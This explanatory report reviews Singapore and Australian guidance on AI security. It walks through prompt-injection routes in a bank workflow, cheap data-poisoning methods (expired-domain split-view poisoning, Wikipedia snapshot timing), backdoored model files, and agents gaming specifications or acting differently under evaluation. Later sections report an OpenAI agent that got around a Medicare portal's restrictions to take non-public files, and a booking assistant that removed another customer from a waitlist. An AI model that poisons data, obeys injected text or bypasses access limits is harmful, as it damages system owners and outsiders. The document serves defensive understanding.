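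The controls on the first step greatly affect the rest of the workflow. If the extraction agent can pass on only a name, a date of birth and an address in a strict format, there is little room for a hidden instruction. The applicant can still lie or forge documents, but banks' existing fraud checks remain useful against this.

Those controls don't block the planted web page, which enters later. If the bank filtered only uploads, the news agent could still pass an attacker's instruction to the agent that rates the risk. Tracing each source separately is tedious, but it would help the bank notice this second route.

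More autonomy would make the system harder to protect. To save time on simple cases, the bank might let a single agent decide which checks each applicant needs. Hidden text in the utility bill could then make the agent skip the sanctions search. The bank could prevent this by keeping that search compulsory and letting the agent choose only among the optional checks.

The employee's approval is the last control before the account opens. It is useful only if the employee has time to look at the passport and the search results, so the bank won't save as much labour as it may have hoped. A reasonable compromise might be to open accounts with low spending limits automatically and keep human approval for the rest. The bank would then have to accept the residual risk that some bad applicants would get through.

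The risk can also outlast the application. If the system copies a free-text note from the form into the customer's record, a support chatbot may read the note months later. The bank should therefore include the customer database and any system that reads from it in its tracing.

### Hosted agents and shared responsibility

The bank in this example can trace its workflow because it built the system. Many organisations will instead subscribe to an agent that another company hosts, and won't be able to see its instructions, the order of its steps or perhaps even which model it uses. CSA addresses these buyers with a shared-responsibility model, common in cloud computing, in which the provider and the customer each secure the parts they control.

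A customer can still trace taint more roughly by treating the hosted agent as a single step and counting all its output as tainted if any untrusted data goes in. The customer usually controls which accounts the agent can use, which files it can open and what happens to its output. The customer can also keep its own log of the agent's actions in the company's systems. It depends on the provider for the rest, so before signing it should ask how the provider tests for prompt injection and whether the provider will give notice of incidents and model changes.

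Some failures don't divide neatly between provider and customer. For example, a malicious email might hijack a hosted assistant and make it delete files in the customer's account. The provider's agent followed the instruction, but the customer gave it permission to delete files, so each could fairly say that the other should have prevented the loss. The international guidelines of November 2023 put more of the burden on suppliers, on the grounds that customers can't see enough to judge the risk. That argument seems stronger for hosted agents than for most other software. A shared-responsibility model is still useful, because only the customer can reduce the agent's permissions in its own systems. But a small business has little power to make a large provider answer its questions.

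### The draft, the final text and related guidance

CSA (2025) released the draft on 22 October 2025, and Josephine Teo, the minister in charge of cybersecurity, announced it that day at Singapore International Cyber Week. The consultation ran until 31 December. Both trade bodies and security companies responded. The American Chamber of Commerce in Singapore (AmChamSG) submitted its *Response to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) Public Consultation* (2025) on 30 December.

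The addendum's basic design stayed the same after the consultation. CSA describes the draft and the final text in almost the same words, with the same approach to assessing risk by capability and the same three kinds of example. Its announcement of the final text doesn't summarise the feedback or show whether the responses changed any of the controls. A line at the top of the announcement still describes the addendum as a release for public consultation, so a system owner with a saved copy should check its date.

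Owners of agents in Singapore can also consider *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from agencies in several countries, and the governance framework for agents that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published in January 2026. Computer Weekly reported that IMDA called its framework a "living document", asked companies for feedback and case studies, and was preparing guidelines for testing agents. IMDA released version 1.5 on 20 May 2026 after consulting more than 60 organisations, according to Global Biz Outlook's *Singapore Strengthens AI Governance with New Agentic AI Framework Update*. The changes dealt with human oversight, the risks of several agents working together, and problems that arise in real deployments.

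CSA is concerned with attackers, while IMDA's governance framework also has to deal with agents that make expensive mistakes on their own. For example, an agent might pay the same invoice twice because it misread the date, and a requirement for human approval might stop the second payment. An organisation can often use the same control against both attacks and mistakes, provided that its security team and the people responsible for governance agree on who gives approval and what that person needs to see.

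## Australian advice on AI use, data and supply chains

ASD, through its Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC), publishes a series of papers for different readers. Visitors to the ACSC's publications page can filter the list by audience: individuals and families, small and medium businesses, larger organisations and critical infrastructure, or government. A café owner who wants help from a chatbot and a bank that trains its own fraud detector will therefore find different advice. CSA wrote one core set of documents for all system owners, later added to it, and lets them choose among the same fourteen principles.

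Four of ASD's papers deal with protecting AI systems in general: one on using AI (January 2024), one on data (May 2025), one on supply chains (October 2025) and one for small businesses (January 2026). ASD covers AI agents in a separate paper. This arrangement suits small businesses best, because they have a paper of their own. A hospital that wants all the relevant advice has to read the other three and combine them itself. The data and supply-chain papers both cover data poisoning.

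Some of ASD's other papers on AI are about cyber defence rather than the security of AI systems. *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, published on 27 May 2026, covers using AI to defend an organisation. On 6 July 2026, ASD published two papers called *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks*, one for small businesses and one for medium-sized businesses, about hackers who use AI to find and exploit vulnerabilities quickly. A company that followed all three papers could still have a chatbot that reveals customers' details in response to a malicious prompt. ASD's landing page, *Artificial intelligence*, partly makes this distinction by separating the use of AI for business from its use in cyber defence.

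### Engaging with artificial intelligence

ASD developed "Engaging with artificial intelligence" with 14 other agencies from 10 countries, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA)'s *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024). CSA was one of those agencies and republished the paper almost nine months before it released its own Guidelines. In the paper, the agencies summarise some important threats and ask organisations to consider how they would manage them. The paper is for organisations that host their own AI systems and those that use someone else's.

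ASD's announcement, *New guidance for engaging with artificial intelligence*, gives medium-sized and large organisations five steps. They should apply the advice alongside the Essential Eight, ASD's list of basic security measures. They should know an AI system's limits and train staff to use it securely, work out how it affects their privacy obligations, and consider whether the AI services they use are secure by design, meaning the maker built in security from the start. They also need suitably qualified staff to set up and maintain the system.

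The work these steps require depends on who hosts the AI. Suppose an insurer runs its own model to assess claims, while a recruitment agency subscribes to a chatbot that summarises job applications. To protect privacy, the insurer has to secure the old claims in its training data, while the agency has to find out where the provider stores the applications and whether it trains its models on them. The insurer needs engineers who can maintain a server and retrain a model. The agency may only need someone who can manage accounts and settings, but that person also has to understand the provider's terms.

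Secure design is harder for the agency to judge because it can only ask the provider questions and decide whether to believe the answers, while the insurer can inspect the software libraries it uses. ASD's five steps still leave more of the checking to the customer than the joint guidelines of November 2023 did.

### The Essential Eight

ASD first published the Essential Eight in 2017, building on four mandatory controls from 2012, according to iTnews' *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years*. The Essential Eight advises organisations to update their applications and operating systems, require multi-factor authentication, restrict administrators' privileges and back up regularly. It also advises them to control which programs can run, turn off risky features in applications and restrict macros, which are small programs inside Microsoft Office documents.

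The list is close to the minimum set of measures that CSA's Companion Guide lacks, but for AI it mostly protects the computers around the model. Updates and multi-factor authentication make it harder for a thief to get into the insurer's server and copy the model. If someone poisons the training data, the insurer can use a backup to return to an earlier version, provided it can tell when the poisoning began.

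The eight measures do much less against attacks that arrive through a model's ordinary inputs. An indirect prompt injection, for example, works much like a malicious macro. In both cases, an attacker hides instructions in a document, and the victim's system may carry them out when it opens the file, but the injected instructions are ordinary text. An administrator can block macros and most employees will hardly notice, but a language model that couldn't read text from documents would be no use to the recruitment agency.

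The measures also don't fit rented AI well. Chris Horlyck, head of cyber security resilience at the ACSC, told iTnews that ASD designed the Essential Eight for computers on an organisation's own premises, and that its controls don't translate cleanly to software hosted by a provider. The recruitment agency can require multi-factor authentication for its chatbot accounts, but it can't update the provider's servers.

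An organisation that follows the Essential Eight receives a single rating, from Maturity Level Zero to Level Three. ASD has changed the requirements for each level as attackers' methods have changed, so an organisation's rating can fall while its security stays the same. IDM's *ASD Flags Next Generation of Essential Eight* (2026) reports that the share of Australian federal entities reaching Level Two overall fell from 25% in 2023 to 15%, then recovered to 22% in 2025. ASD says the 2025 share was lower than in 2023 because it introduced stricter Level Two requirements in November 2023. Even so, the advice to apply the AI paper alongside the Essential Eight relied on controls that most federal entities had not fully implemented to Level Two.

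In October 2026, ASD released ASD Essentials to replace its Essential Eight. It sets out the security outcomes organisations should achieve and lets them choose how, according to iTnews' *ASD's Essential Eight replacement moves away from maturity ladder*. Organisations report separately on each area, such as identity services or internet-connected systems, and support their ratings with evidence such as independent tests. Both frameworks will stay on ASD's website for now, and government agencies will be assessed against both next year.

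ASD has therefore moved towards CSA's view that organisations should choose their own measures, though it still gives specific examples, such as phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication. The change should help organisations that rent AI systems, because one of the initial chapters covers cloud services. The others cover enterprise IT and operational technology (the systems that control physical equipment), according to Information Age's *ASD overhauls Essential Eight with new cyber framework* (2026). None is specifically about AI, but Horlyck said in June that AI agents might get their own chapter because prompt injection and the access rights of non-human users differ so much from what conventional controls deal with.

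IDM reported that Ghaith Kayed, a cyber strategist, would have expanded the list to an "Essential Ten", adding controls for the integrity of AI systems and the provenance of data. Provenance records would suit the insurer, which trains a model, but the recruitment agency has no training data to record, so the tenth control would not apply to it. CSA argues that AI systems are too varied for one set of controls, which seems right for this kind of addition.

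### The joint paper on AI data security

ASD's ACSC (2025) published the data paper on its website on 23 May 2025, but the paper is mainly American. The AI Security Center of the US National Security Agency (NSA) is listed as the first author, ahead of two other US agencies, ASD, and the cyber security centres of New Zealand and the UK. The NSA (2025) had announced the paper a day earlier as its own centre's release. The intended readers include US defence contractors and federal agencies, and the advice includes using storage devices that meet a US federal standard. An Australian hospital can use most of the advice but may have to find local equivalents for some of the standards.

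The agencies recommend ten practices, several of which, such as encryption and secure deletion, would suit any valuable data. Those for tracking changes are more particular to AI, because someone who can alter a model's training data can alter how the model makes decisions. A hospital that collects 50,000 X-rays to train a model could combine them as follows:

1. Record where each X-ray came from. This is its provenance.
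2. Compute a cryptographic hash of each file, which is a short code calculated from the contents. If anyone changes a single pixel, the code no longer matches.
3. Add a digital signature to the original version to prove who approved it. When a radiologist corrects a label, the radiologist signs the new version.
4. Store each version in a database that lets people add entries but not alter old ones.
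5. Check the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, stop the training and audit the data.

If the hospital later learns that one clinic's X-rays were fakes, it can find and remove them all. It can also see who changed a label and when. But the records can't show whether a label is correct, because a radiologist who signs a false label, by mistake or for a bribe, still creates a valid entry.

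The agencies therefore also suggest ways to find bad data by examining its content. A program can look for statistically unusual examples before training, or the hospital can train several models on different data and compare their answers. Another suggestion is to add enough clean examples to outnumber the poisoned ones, which the agencies say works only if few examples are poisoned. This method is probably least reliable against a backdoor. If the trigger is a small mark in the corner of an X-ray that appears only in poisoned examples, extra X-rays without the mark won't teach the model to ignore it.

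One of the simplest practices is to classify an AI system's output at the same level as its input. If a hospital gives a chatbot a confidential report, it should treat the answer as confidential too. This would have helped in Wong's example of the intern and the unpublished financial figures, because the sample report would have been as restricted as the real one.

Besides the data supply chain and malicious changes, the agencies cover data drift. Their rule of thumb is that gradual changes are more likely to be drift, while abrupt and dramatic ones are more likely to be an attack. This helps in deciding what to investigate first, but it isn't enough to confirm or rule out an attack. One of the agencies' own examples of drift is a data source that switches from miles to kilometres, which would change the numbers overnight without any attacker. A patient attacker could also poison the data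 a little at a time, or plant a backdoor that doesn't affect measured performance.

### Poisoning a dataset through expired domains

The agencies devote a large part of the paper to datasets collected from the web. Two of the attacks they describe come from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023). For one of these, an attacker needs little more than the money to buy expired domains that a dataset links to.

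Developers train image models on enormous collections of pictures with captions. The curator of such a dataset may publish only a list of web addresses and captions, so that each developer has to download the pictures from the original websites. The list stays the same, but the websites can change hands. When the owner of a domain, such as a hobbyist's photography site, stops paying for it, anyone can buy it. An attacker could exploit this in five steps:

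1. Download the public list and extract the domain names.
2. Find the domains that have expired.
3. Buy those that host the most useful pictures for the money.
4. Put new pictures at the old addresses.
5. Wait for a developer to download the dataset.

This is called split-view poisoning, because the curator and the developer see different pictures at the same address. The attacker can't change the captions, which are in the curator's list, but can choose which pictures to replace. For example, the attacker could replace pictures whose captions mention a stop sign with photographs of a speed limit sign.

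According to the data paper, an attacker could often buy control of enough of a dataset to poison it effectively for roughly $1,000. For COYO-700M, a list of about 700 million captioned pictures, $60 could be enough. Controlling one in 10,000 of those pictures would still give the attacker 70,000. These figures come from research published in 2023, and different domains have expired since then, so they may not match today's prices. They are still good evidence that this kind of poisoning didn't require a wealthy attacker.

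Publishing hashes is a defence that takes little effort. When curators add a picture to the list, they can compute its hash and publish it beside the address. The developer computes the hash again after downloading the picture, and discards the picture if the two don't match. This also discards some harmless pictures, because a website that compresses its images changes their hashes. A bigger difficulty is that the curator has to record the hashes before an attacker replaces any pictures. If an old list has no hashes, the developer can't reliably add them now, since the picture at the address may already be the attacker's.

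The other attack the agencies take from the study exploits timing. Wikipedia publishes a copy of its contents twice a month, at known times. An attacker can make false edits just before a copy is made, so that they get into the dataset before volunteers can remove them. The agencies cite an estimate that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. A hash wouldn't prevent this, because it would only confirm that the developer had received an exact copy of the false text. The remedies are to copy pages in a random order, or to freeze edits until someone has reviewed them.

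Data collected by a web crawler may have no curator and no original version to compare it with. Developers can require a picture and caption to appear together on many websites before accepting the pair, so an attacker would have to control many of those sites. The agencies advise organisations not to use such data for now if they can't check it properly.

Most system owners won't download 700 million pictures themselves, but they may buy a model from a company that did. The agencies say customers should strongly consider requiring a formal certificate that the model or dataset is free from "known compromised data". The word "known" makes this a weak promise, because a supplier that never checked for poisoning could honestly sign it. The agencies also suggest that suppliers should ideally show how they filtered their data and provide test results, which is more useful.

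### The paper on AI supply chains

ASD's ACSC (2025) published the supply-chain paper on 16 October 2025 and revised it on 5 March 2026. ASD led the work this time. A partner agency, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, wrote in *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations for artificial intelligence* that it had "joined" ASD. The seven partner agencies also include Singapore's CSA and Japan's National Cybersecurity Office, so Singapore, Australia and Japan all back the advice.

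ASD divides the supply chain into five components and gives questions that owners can ask themselves or their suppliers, such as how a supplier checks the training data for tampering.

| Component | What can go wrong | Some of ASD's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Someone poisons the data, or an attacker extracts it from the trained model | Test outside data on an isolated system first, and remove sensitive details that the model doesn't need |
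| Models | A downloaded model contains malware or a backdoor | Use safe file formats, test the model's behaviour and keep a register of approved versions |
| Software | A library has a serious flaw, or a malicious package has almost the same name as a trusted one | Scan the software, check its signatures and keep a list of its components |
| Infrastructure and hardware | The drivers or built-in software of AI chips have flaws | Accept only signed drivers and manage the hardware through a separate network |
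| Third-party services | A supplier suffers a breach, or each side thinks the other is responsible for security | Assess the supplier and put security requirements in the contract |

ASD acknowledges that its advice on software and hardware is mostly ordinary cybersecurity, but the risk is real. In 2024, attackers compromised a published AI library, and people who installed it unknowingly installed a program that mined cryptocurrency for someone else.

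The advice on models will be less familiar to an ordinary security team. To share a trained model, a developer saves it as a file, a process called serialisation. Some file formats can hold program code as well as the model's parameters, and the code runs when someone loads the file. An attacker can add malicious code to a useful model and upload it to a public website. ASD cites 2025 research showing that such files were still getting onto popular sharing platforms without security checks flagging them.

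The best defence is a file format that can store only a model's parameters. According to ASD, safe formats rarely have significant downsides. They also don't depend on anyone recognising the latest malware, so a company that downloads models should probably start with this control.

A safe format won't remove a backdoor, however, because the backdoor is in the model's parameters. A hash can show that the company has the same file the publisher released, but the publisher may have released a poisoned model. ASD warns about this limit for data, and it applies to models too. The company then has to rely on the publisher's reputation and on tests of the model's behaviour, which can easily miss a backdoor.

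ASD also suggests altering a downloaded model, for instance by pruning, which removes some of its parameters. This can break up malware hidden among them and reduce some kinds of poisoning, but often makes the model perform worse. A company might accept that if it needs an unfamiliar model for one narrow task. Otherwise, it would usually do better to choose a more trustworthy model.

In the March 2026 revision, ASD added advice to quarantine outside data and expanded its advice on testing, according to its summary of the changes, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026). ASD now also advises companies that test a model by comparing its answers with a reference dataset to protect that dataset, because an attacker who can alter it can make a poisoned model appear to pass.

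ASD also removed three statistics, a change the summary doesn't mention. The original version, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), cited surveys in which about 65% of organisations had been affected by an AI-related data leak, 13% had reported breaches of their AI systems and about 25% had been victims of data poisoning. The revised text replaces the first figure with a majority and the other two with "several" organisations.

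ASD was probably right to remove the 25% figure. It warns in the same paper that data poisoning is hard to detect, so it is unclear how the surveyed organisations could have known whether it had happened to them. But ASD kept a statement that joint reporting on AI data security had "confirmed" that attackers are already poisoning training data. If this refers to the May 2025 data paper, it is too strong. The agencies wrote there that malicious actors use data poisoning, but their evidence is research on what attackers could do, and they describe no actual case. An owner deciding how much to spend on this risk would do better to consider how much harm a poisoned model could do in its business.

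The advice on contracts may be the most valuable part for organisations that use a supplier's AI. ASD suggests terms that restrict the supplier's use of the customer's data, give the customer a right to audit, require continuity of service and set out each party's responsibilities. Unlike a large bank, a business with six employees usually can't negotiate these terms and has to accept the standard contract or find another supplier.

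### The guidance for small businesses

ASD's ACSC worked with New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre and the Council of Small Business Organisations Australia on a separate guide for small businesses, published on 14 January 2026 (NCSC-NZ, 2026). It is meant for businesses that use cloud-based AI products such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot and have no security specialist on staff.

Most of the measures in the supply-chain paper therefore do not apply to the owner of a small business, who has no model files to scan and no training data to sign. The owner still has to decide which supplier to use, what information to give it, when to trust the AI's answers and whom to call when something goes wrong.

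ASD organises the guide around data leaks, unreliable or manipulated answers, and weaknesses in suppliers. It illustrates each risk with a real case:

- In early 2025, a contractor for an Australian organisation uploaded the names, contact details and health records of people involved in a government program to an AI system.
- In 2025, a lawyer submitted a court document containing cases that an AI tool had invented, and was later barred from owning or operating a law practice.
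- In April 2024, an education business discovered a breach affecting tens of thousands of students, parents, guardians and staff. A hacker had exploited a vulnerability for which a security update was available, but nobody had installed it.

As ASD describes them, none of these cases is an attack on an AI system. The contractor made a mistake, the lawyer trusted an invented answer, and the hacker got in through a flaw that may have had nothing to do with AI. CSA would have excluded at least the lawyer's case from its Guidelines. ASD's choice of cases is still sensible for a small business, because an employee who pastes a customer's medical history into a chatbot is probably more likely to cause trouble than a hacker who queries the chatbot to reconstruct its training data.

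The guide includes advice on running a customer chatbot. A physiotherapy clinic, for example, might want one to answer questions and take bookings. Following ASD's advice, the clinic would have the chatbot collect only the details it needs, perhaps a name, phone number and preferred time. The clinic would choose a reputable supplier with clear data policies and look for a contract that covers data protection, breach notification and service reliability. If a patient asked whether to keep exercising with a painful knee, a physiotherapist would review the answer before anyone acted on it.

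Collecting little data is the strongest of these measures because it still works if the others fail. A prompt injection can't make the chatbot reveal medical records it never received. But the clinic also has to consider what the chatbot can read, because a chatbot connected to the whole appointment system may have access to notes about every patient, however little it collects from each visitor. ASD's example doesn't cover this kind of connection, which the supplier may offer as a convenient feature.

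The guide ends with a checklist of nine statements for the owner to tick. Four concern the business's data: what the owner can safely share, what data the tool collects and where it is stored, who owns the data, and whether the supplier will train on it. The others cover the benefits and risks of AI, checking answers, training staff, the supplier's commitment to security, and the process for handling an incident. An owner could probably complete most of the checklist in an afternoon by reading the supplier's terms and settings.

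The checklist doesn't mention prompt injection, multi-factor authentication or security updates. ASD explains prompt injection elsewhere in the guide, and a business that rents a chatbot can do little to stop it. Leaving out the other two is harder to justify. An owner with no technical training can usually turn on multi-factor authentication in a few minutes, and without it a stolen password would let someone read everything the clinic has typed into its AI account. Security updates would have prevented the breach at the education business.

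The owner will also struggle to judge whether a supplier takes security seriously. ASD suggests looking for a recognised framework, and its glossary gives the example of certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. A certificate is easy to check and more reliable than an advertisement, but it is very weak evidence of whether a stranger could get the chatbot to do something it shouldn't by talking to it.

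The Australian Signals Directorate tells small businesses to contact the supplier first when an AI tool goes wrong, and it gives separate contacts for reporting security incidents and data breaches. A clinic that uses a chatbot, for example, may have to rely on the supplier to investigate, since the supplier keeps most of the evidence. But the clinic should know in advance how to disconnect the chatbot from its website and appointment system, so that it can do so without waiting for the supplier to reply.

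## The joint guidance on AI agents and the Medicare portal incident

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026, almost seven weeks before CSA's addendum, and CISA (2026) announced it the same day. The two agencies wrote it with the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. These five countries share intelligence in the Five Eyes alliance, which probably explains why Singapore and Japan did not sign, although both had backed ASD's supply-chain paper the previous October.

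The agencies wrote the joint guidance for governments, critical infrastructure and industry. It mainly covers agents built on large language models. It includes risks from an agent's own behaviour, whether or not an attacker is involved, while CSA's 2024 Guidelines exclude cybersecurity risks introduced by AI systems. The joint guidance should therefore be useful in cases like the one in June, when an OpenAI agent looking for health statistics got into an Australian government website without permission.

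### Five kinds of risk

The agencies sort the risks of agents into five overlapping categories and illustrate them with hypothetical cases.

- *Privilege risks* arise when an agent has more access than its work requires. For example, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises one minor tool in the agent's workflow inherits all of that access and can approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.
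- *Design and configuration risks* come from the way developers set up the system. A customer-support agent might check permissions only when it starts, so it continues to rely on an old approval after an attacker has taken over one of its components.
- *Behaviour risks* cover agents that act in ways their owners didn't want. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might turn off security updates because they require restarts. The agencies call this specification gaming, which means achieving the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose.
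- *Structural risks* come from the connections between agents and tools. One agent's invented answer can become another agent's input, so a small fault can spread through the whole system.
- *Accountability risks* arise when several agents contribute to a decision. If they approve a wrong payment, the owner may be unable to work out which agent or design choice caused the error.

Behaviour risks will be the least familiar to a security team because they can cause damage without an attacker, as with the uptime agent. The agencies' longer example in this category involves a malicious insider, who asks an agent that installs security patches to clean up the firewall logs as well. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. Tighter permissions would prevent this, but they would help less with the uptime agent, which may need some control over updates to do its job.

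### Privileges, monitoring and gradual deployment

The agencies recommend more than a hundred practices, arranged by stage from design to operation. The design advice is mainly for developers, and the advice on deployment and operation is for vendors and operators. An organisation buying an agent can use the developers' sections to prepare questions for the seller. Apart from an appendix of prerequisites, the agencies don't show which practices to adopt first, so a small organisation will have the same difficulty as with CSA's catalogue.

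The advice on privileges is the most detailed. Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity, and the system should refuse any agent that isn't on a register of trusted ones. Credentials should expire when a job ends, and the system should check permissions at every request. For instance, an invoice agent might get access to one supplier's file for ten minutes, so credentials stolen the next day would be useless. The agencies also want to prevent agents from changing their own privileges.

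The joint guidance advises operators to record everything an agent does, including its tool calls and reasoning, and to deny agents write access to the logs. It acknowledges that the logs can become enormous and repetitive, and that agents can work faster than people can follow. Operators therefore need automatic checks that can pause an agent when it departs from its usual pattern or when its actions don't match its stated intentions. On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a reminder that again mentioned live monitoring, alerts and a way to halt an agent.

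Some actions should wait for a person's approval. The system's designers or operators should decide which ones, since an agent that chose for itself could decide that approval was unnecessary. The agencies' examples are resetting a system, deleting critical records and sending traffic out of the organisation's network (network egress).

The agencies also recommend deploying agents gradually. A shop could start by letting an agent draft refunds for an employee to issue, then let it issue refunds below $20, and raise the limit if it performs well. If it makes serious mistakes, the shop should restrict it again. This is sensible, but a good record in a trial is imperfect evidence because, as the agencies warn, agents may behave differently when someone is evaluating them.

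### Which tasks to give an agent

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", and to consider other solutions first, including getting rid of a process that isn't worth automating. Until standards and testing methods mature, the agencies say organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and should value reversibility over efficiency.

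This is hard to reconcile with other parts of the paper. The agencies note that agents already operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and they recommend that several agents and a person approve high-stakes actions. An organisation that gave agents only low-risk tasks should rarely need that control. The agencies presumably expect many readers to go further than they advise.

It is also hard to tell in advance whether a task is low-risk. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reported that in August 2026, ASD's cyber security centre applied the joint guidance to an AI assistant that had been booking gym classes for its user. While doing this task, which few people would have called high-risk, the assistant reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it couldn't undo.

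The centre treated this as specification gaming, in which the agent's action conflicts with what its user intended. The user did get the classes, but the action harmed the gym and the other customer, neither of whom had chosen to use the agent.

### The Medicare portal incident

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency responsible for it, ran a separate portal where researchers could look up aggregated statistics. In June 2026, OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian health body, it got around the Medicare portal's restrictions and retrieved both public and non-public files.

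Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November. The dates below are in Australian Eastern Standard Time. It was still 18 June in the United States when the agent got in, which is probably why some reports give that date.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal |
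| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Services Australia's security team finds the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | The team confirms that the portal has a vulnerability |
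| About 19 September | The news reaches the Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator |
| 24 September | Australians learn of the incident, and the government sets up a rapid review |
| 10 November | The government accepts the review's 18 recommendations |

According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI found that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files, but found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" and said that the agent's contacts with three other government websites appeared entirely normal.

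That reassurance may not have held for all three sites. One belonged to the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, and the state's premier has said that an OpenAI agent accessed a research database there, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026).

The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported on 29 September that OpenAI had apologised and promised an Australian task force to help prevent further incidents. In October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney that the company's response had not been good enough. He said OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and an alarm sounds if one interacts with the internet in an unexpected way. Infobae reports Kwon as saying that this allowed the company to notify New South Wales of another improper access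 within 48 hours.

The public still knows little about why nobody in the government noticed the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in September that investigators would look into this, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). But the government withheld the review's findings and published only its recommendations, according to *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a post on Bot Mutiny, a site that tracks AI incidents. The emails show how long each step took after OpenAI's notice arrived, but the breach had already gone undetected for almost three months.

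### What the guidance asked of OpenAI

The joint guidance already contained advice that might have prevented the incident. The agencies tell developers to train agents in simulated, controlled environments, so that they learn the consequences of their actions without doing real harm. An agent without the usual safeguards could have practised its research on saved copies of websites. This would have been less realistic, since saved pages can't do everything a live site does, but a mistake would have stayed inside OpenAI. The alarm Kwon described is also close to the monitoring the agencies had recommended in May.

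However, most of the guidance is about protecting the organisation that uses the agent. Least privilege, for example, works well inside a company because the company can decide which of its files and accounts an agent may open. On the public internet, an agent can try any website, and the website's owner decides what visitors may see. The agent's operator has to make the agent respect that decision. The agencies suggest giving agents explicit "do-not-do" rules, which could include a rule to stop when a website refuses access, but they leave it to the operator to think of that rule.

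The difference is greatest after something has gone wrong. The agencies advise organisations to prepare for "agent compromise", in which an attacker takes over an agent, but nobody had taken over OpenAI's agent. Once the company knew what had happened, its most urgent task was to warn Services Australia, but the agencies give no advice on warning the owner of a system that an organisation's agent has entered. The international guidelines of November 2023 ask suppliers to be open with their customers about risks, but Services Australia was not acting as OpenAI's customer in this incident.

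CSA's addendum, published two days before the incident, would have been little help either. Its taint tracing is meant to find what an attacker could influence, but in the Medicare case no attacker had planted anything, and the agent itself harmed an outside system.

Many of the agencies' controls incidentally protect other people. Requiring human approval for outbound network connections, or limiting the agent to a list of permitted websites, would have given OpenAI a chance to stop it. But an operator that reads the guidance only to protect itself may see little reason to adopt these controls, because approving every connection slows down a research agent and the operator loses nothing directly if the agent breaks into someone else's website. The joint paper comes closest to addressing this problem in its appendix, which advises owners to understand each component's possible external effects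 before using it.

### What the guidance asked of Services Australia and the government

To Services Australia, the agent was an intruder, so ordinary cybersecurity advice applied. Government agencies had recently received a lot of such advice. The Protective Security Policy Framework's *Policy Advisory*, available by May 2026, warned them that advanced AI increases the danger from known vulnerabilities and legacy systems. According to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*, it directed them to the Essential Eight and ASD's more detailed security manual, and said they didn't need the most advanced AI models to stay protected. ASD's annex included advice to replace or isolate legacy IT, as Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks* reported.

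This fits the portal well, since it was a dated legacy system. After the incident, the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, asked for its data to move to the government's newer, better-protected platform. Had that happened before June, the agent would have had no old portal to get into. An agency can't replace every old system in a few weeks, so the incident doesn't prove that Services Australia ignored the advisory. But isolating a system is usually quicker than replacing it, and a statistics portal can go offline without much harm because researchers who want aggregate figures can generally wait a day. ASD's ACSC advises the boards of large organisations to accept brief outages of internet-facing services so that staff can fix vulnerabilities quickly.

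Services Australia's handling of incidents had also drawn criticism before. GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024) reported that the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) found the agency's arrangements only "partly effective" in June 2024. Services Australia agreed to all ten recommendations ANAO lists for it. The auditors were mainly concerned with whether the agency could keep working and recover after a major breach, so their report is weak evidence about its ability to detect a quiet one two years later.

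The agency had an address where outsiders could report vulnerabilities, which is good practice. But OpenAI's email went unnoticed there for 35 and a half hours, though a daily check should presumably have found it on the day it arrived. Staff then spent several days confirming the vulnerability, as they might for any outside report. OpenAI had written that its own model had read internal files, so the company was reporting an intrusion as well as a vulnerability, which was a reason to tell senior officials before staff finished the technical work.

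OpenAI could have contacted the government more directly. Marles had met its chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It is unclear whether Altman knew of the breach by then, but the company's security team had documented it weeks earlier. The government could not cite a rule requiring disclosure, because AI companies can decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

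### Singapore's replies of October 2026

The incident prompted members of Singapore's parliament to ask whether their government was prepared. In a written reply on 6 October, the digital development minister, Josephine Teo, said that no government agency had received a report of an attack on its systems by an unsupervised AI agent. This offers limited reassurance, because Services Australia could have said the same in August, two months after the breach.

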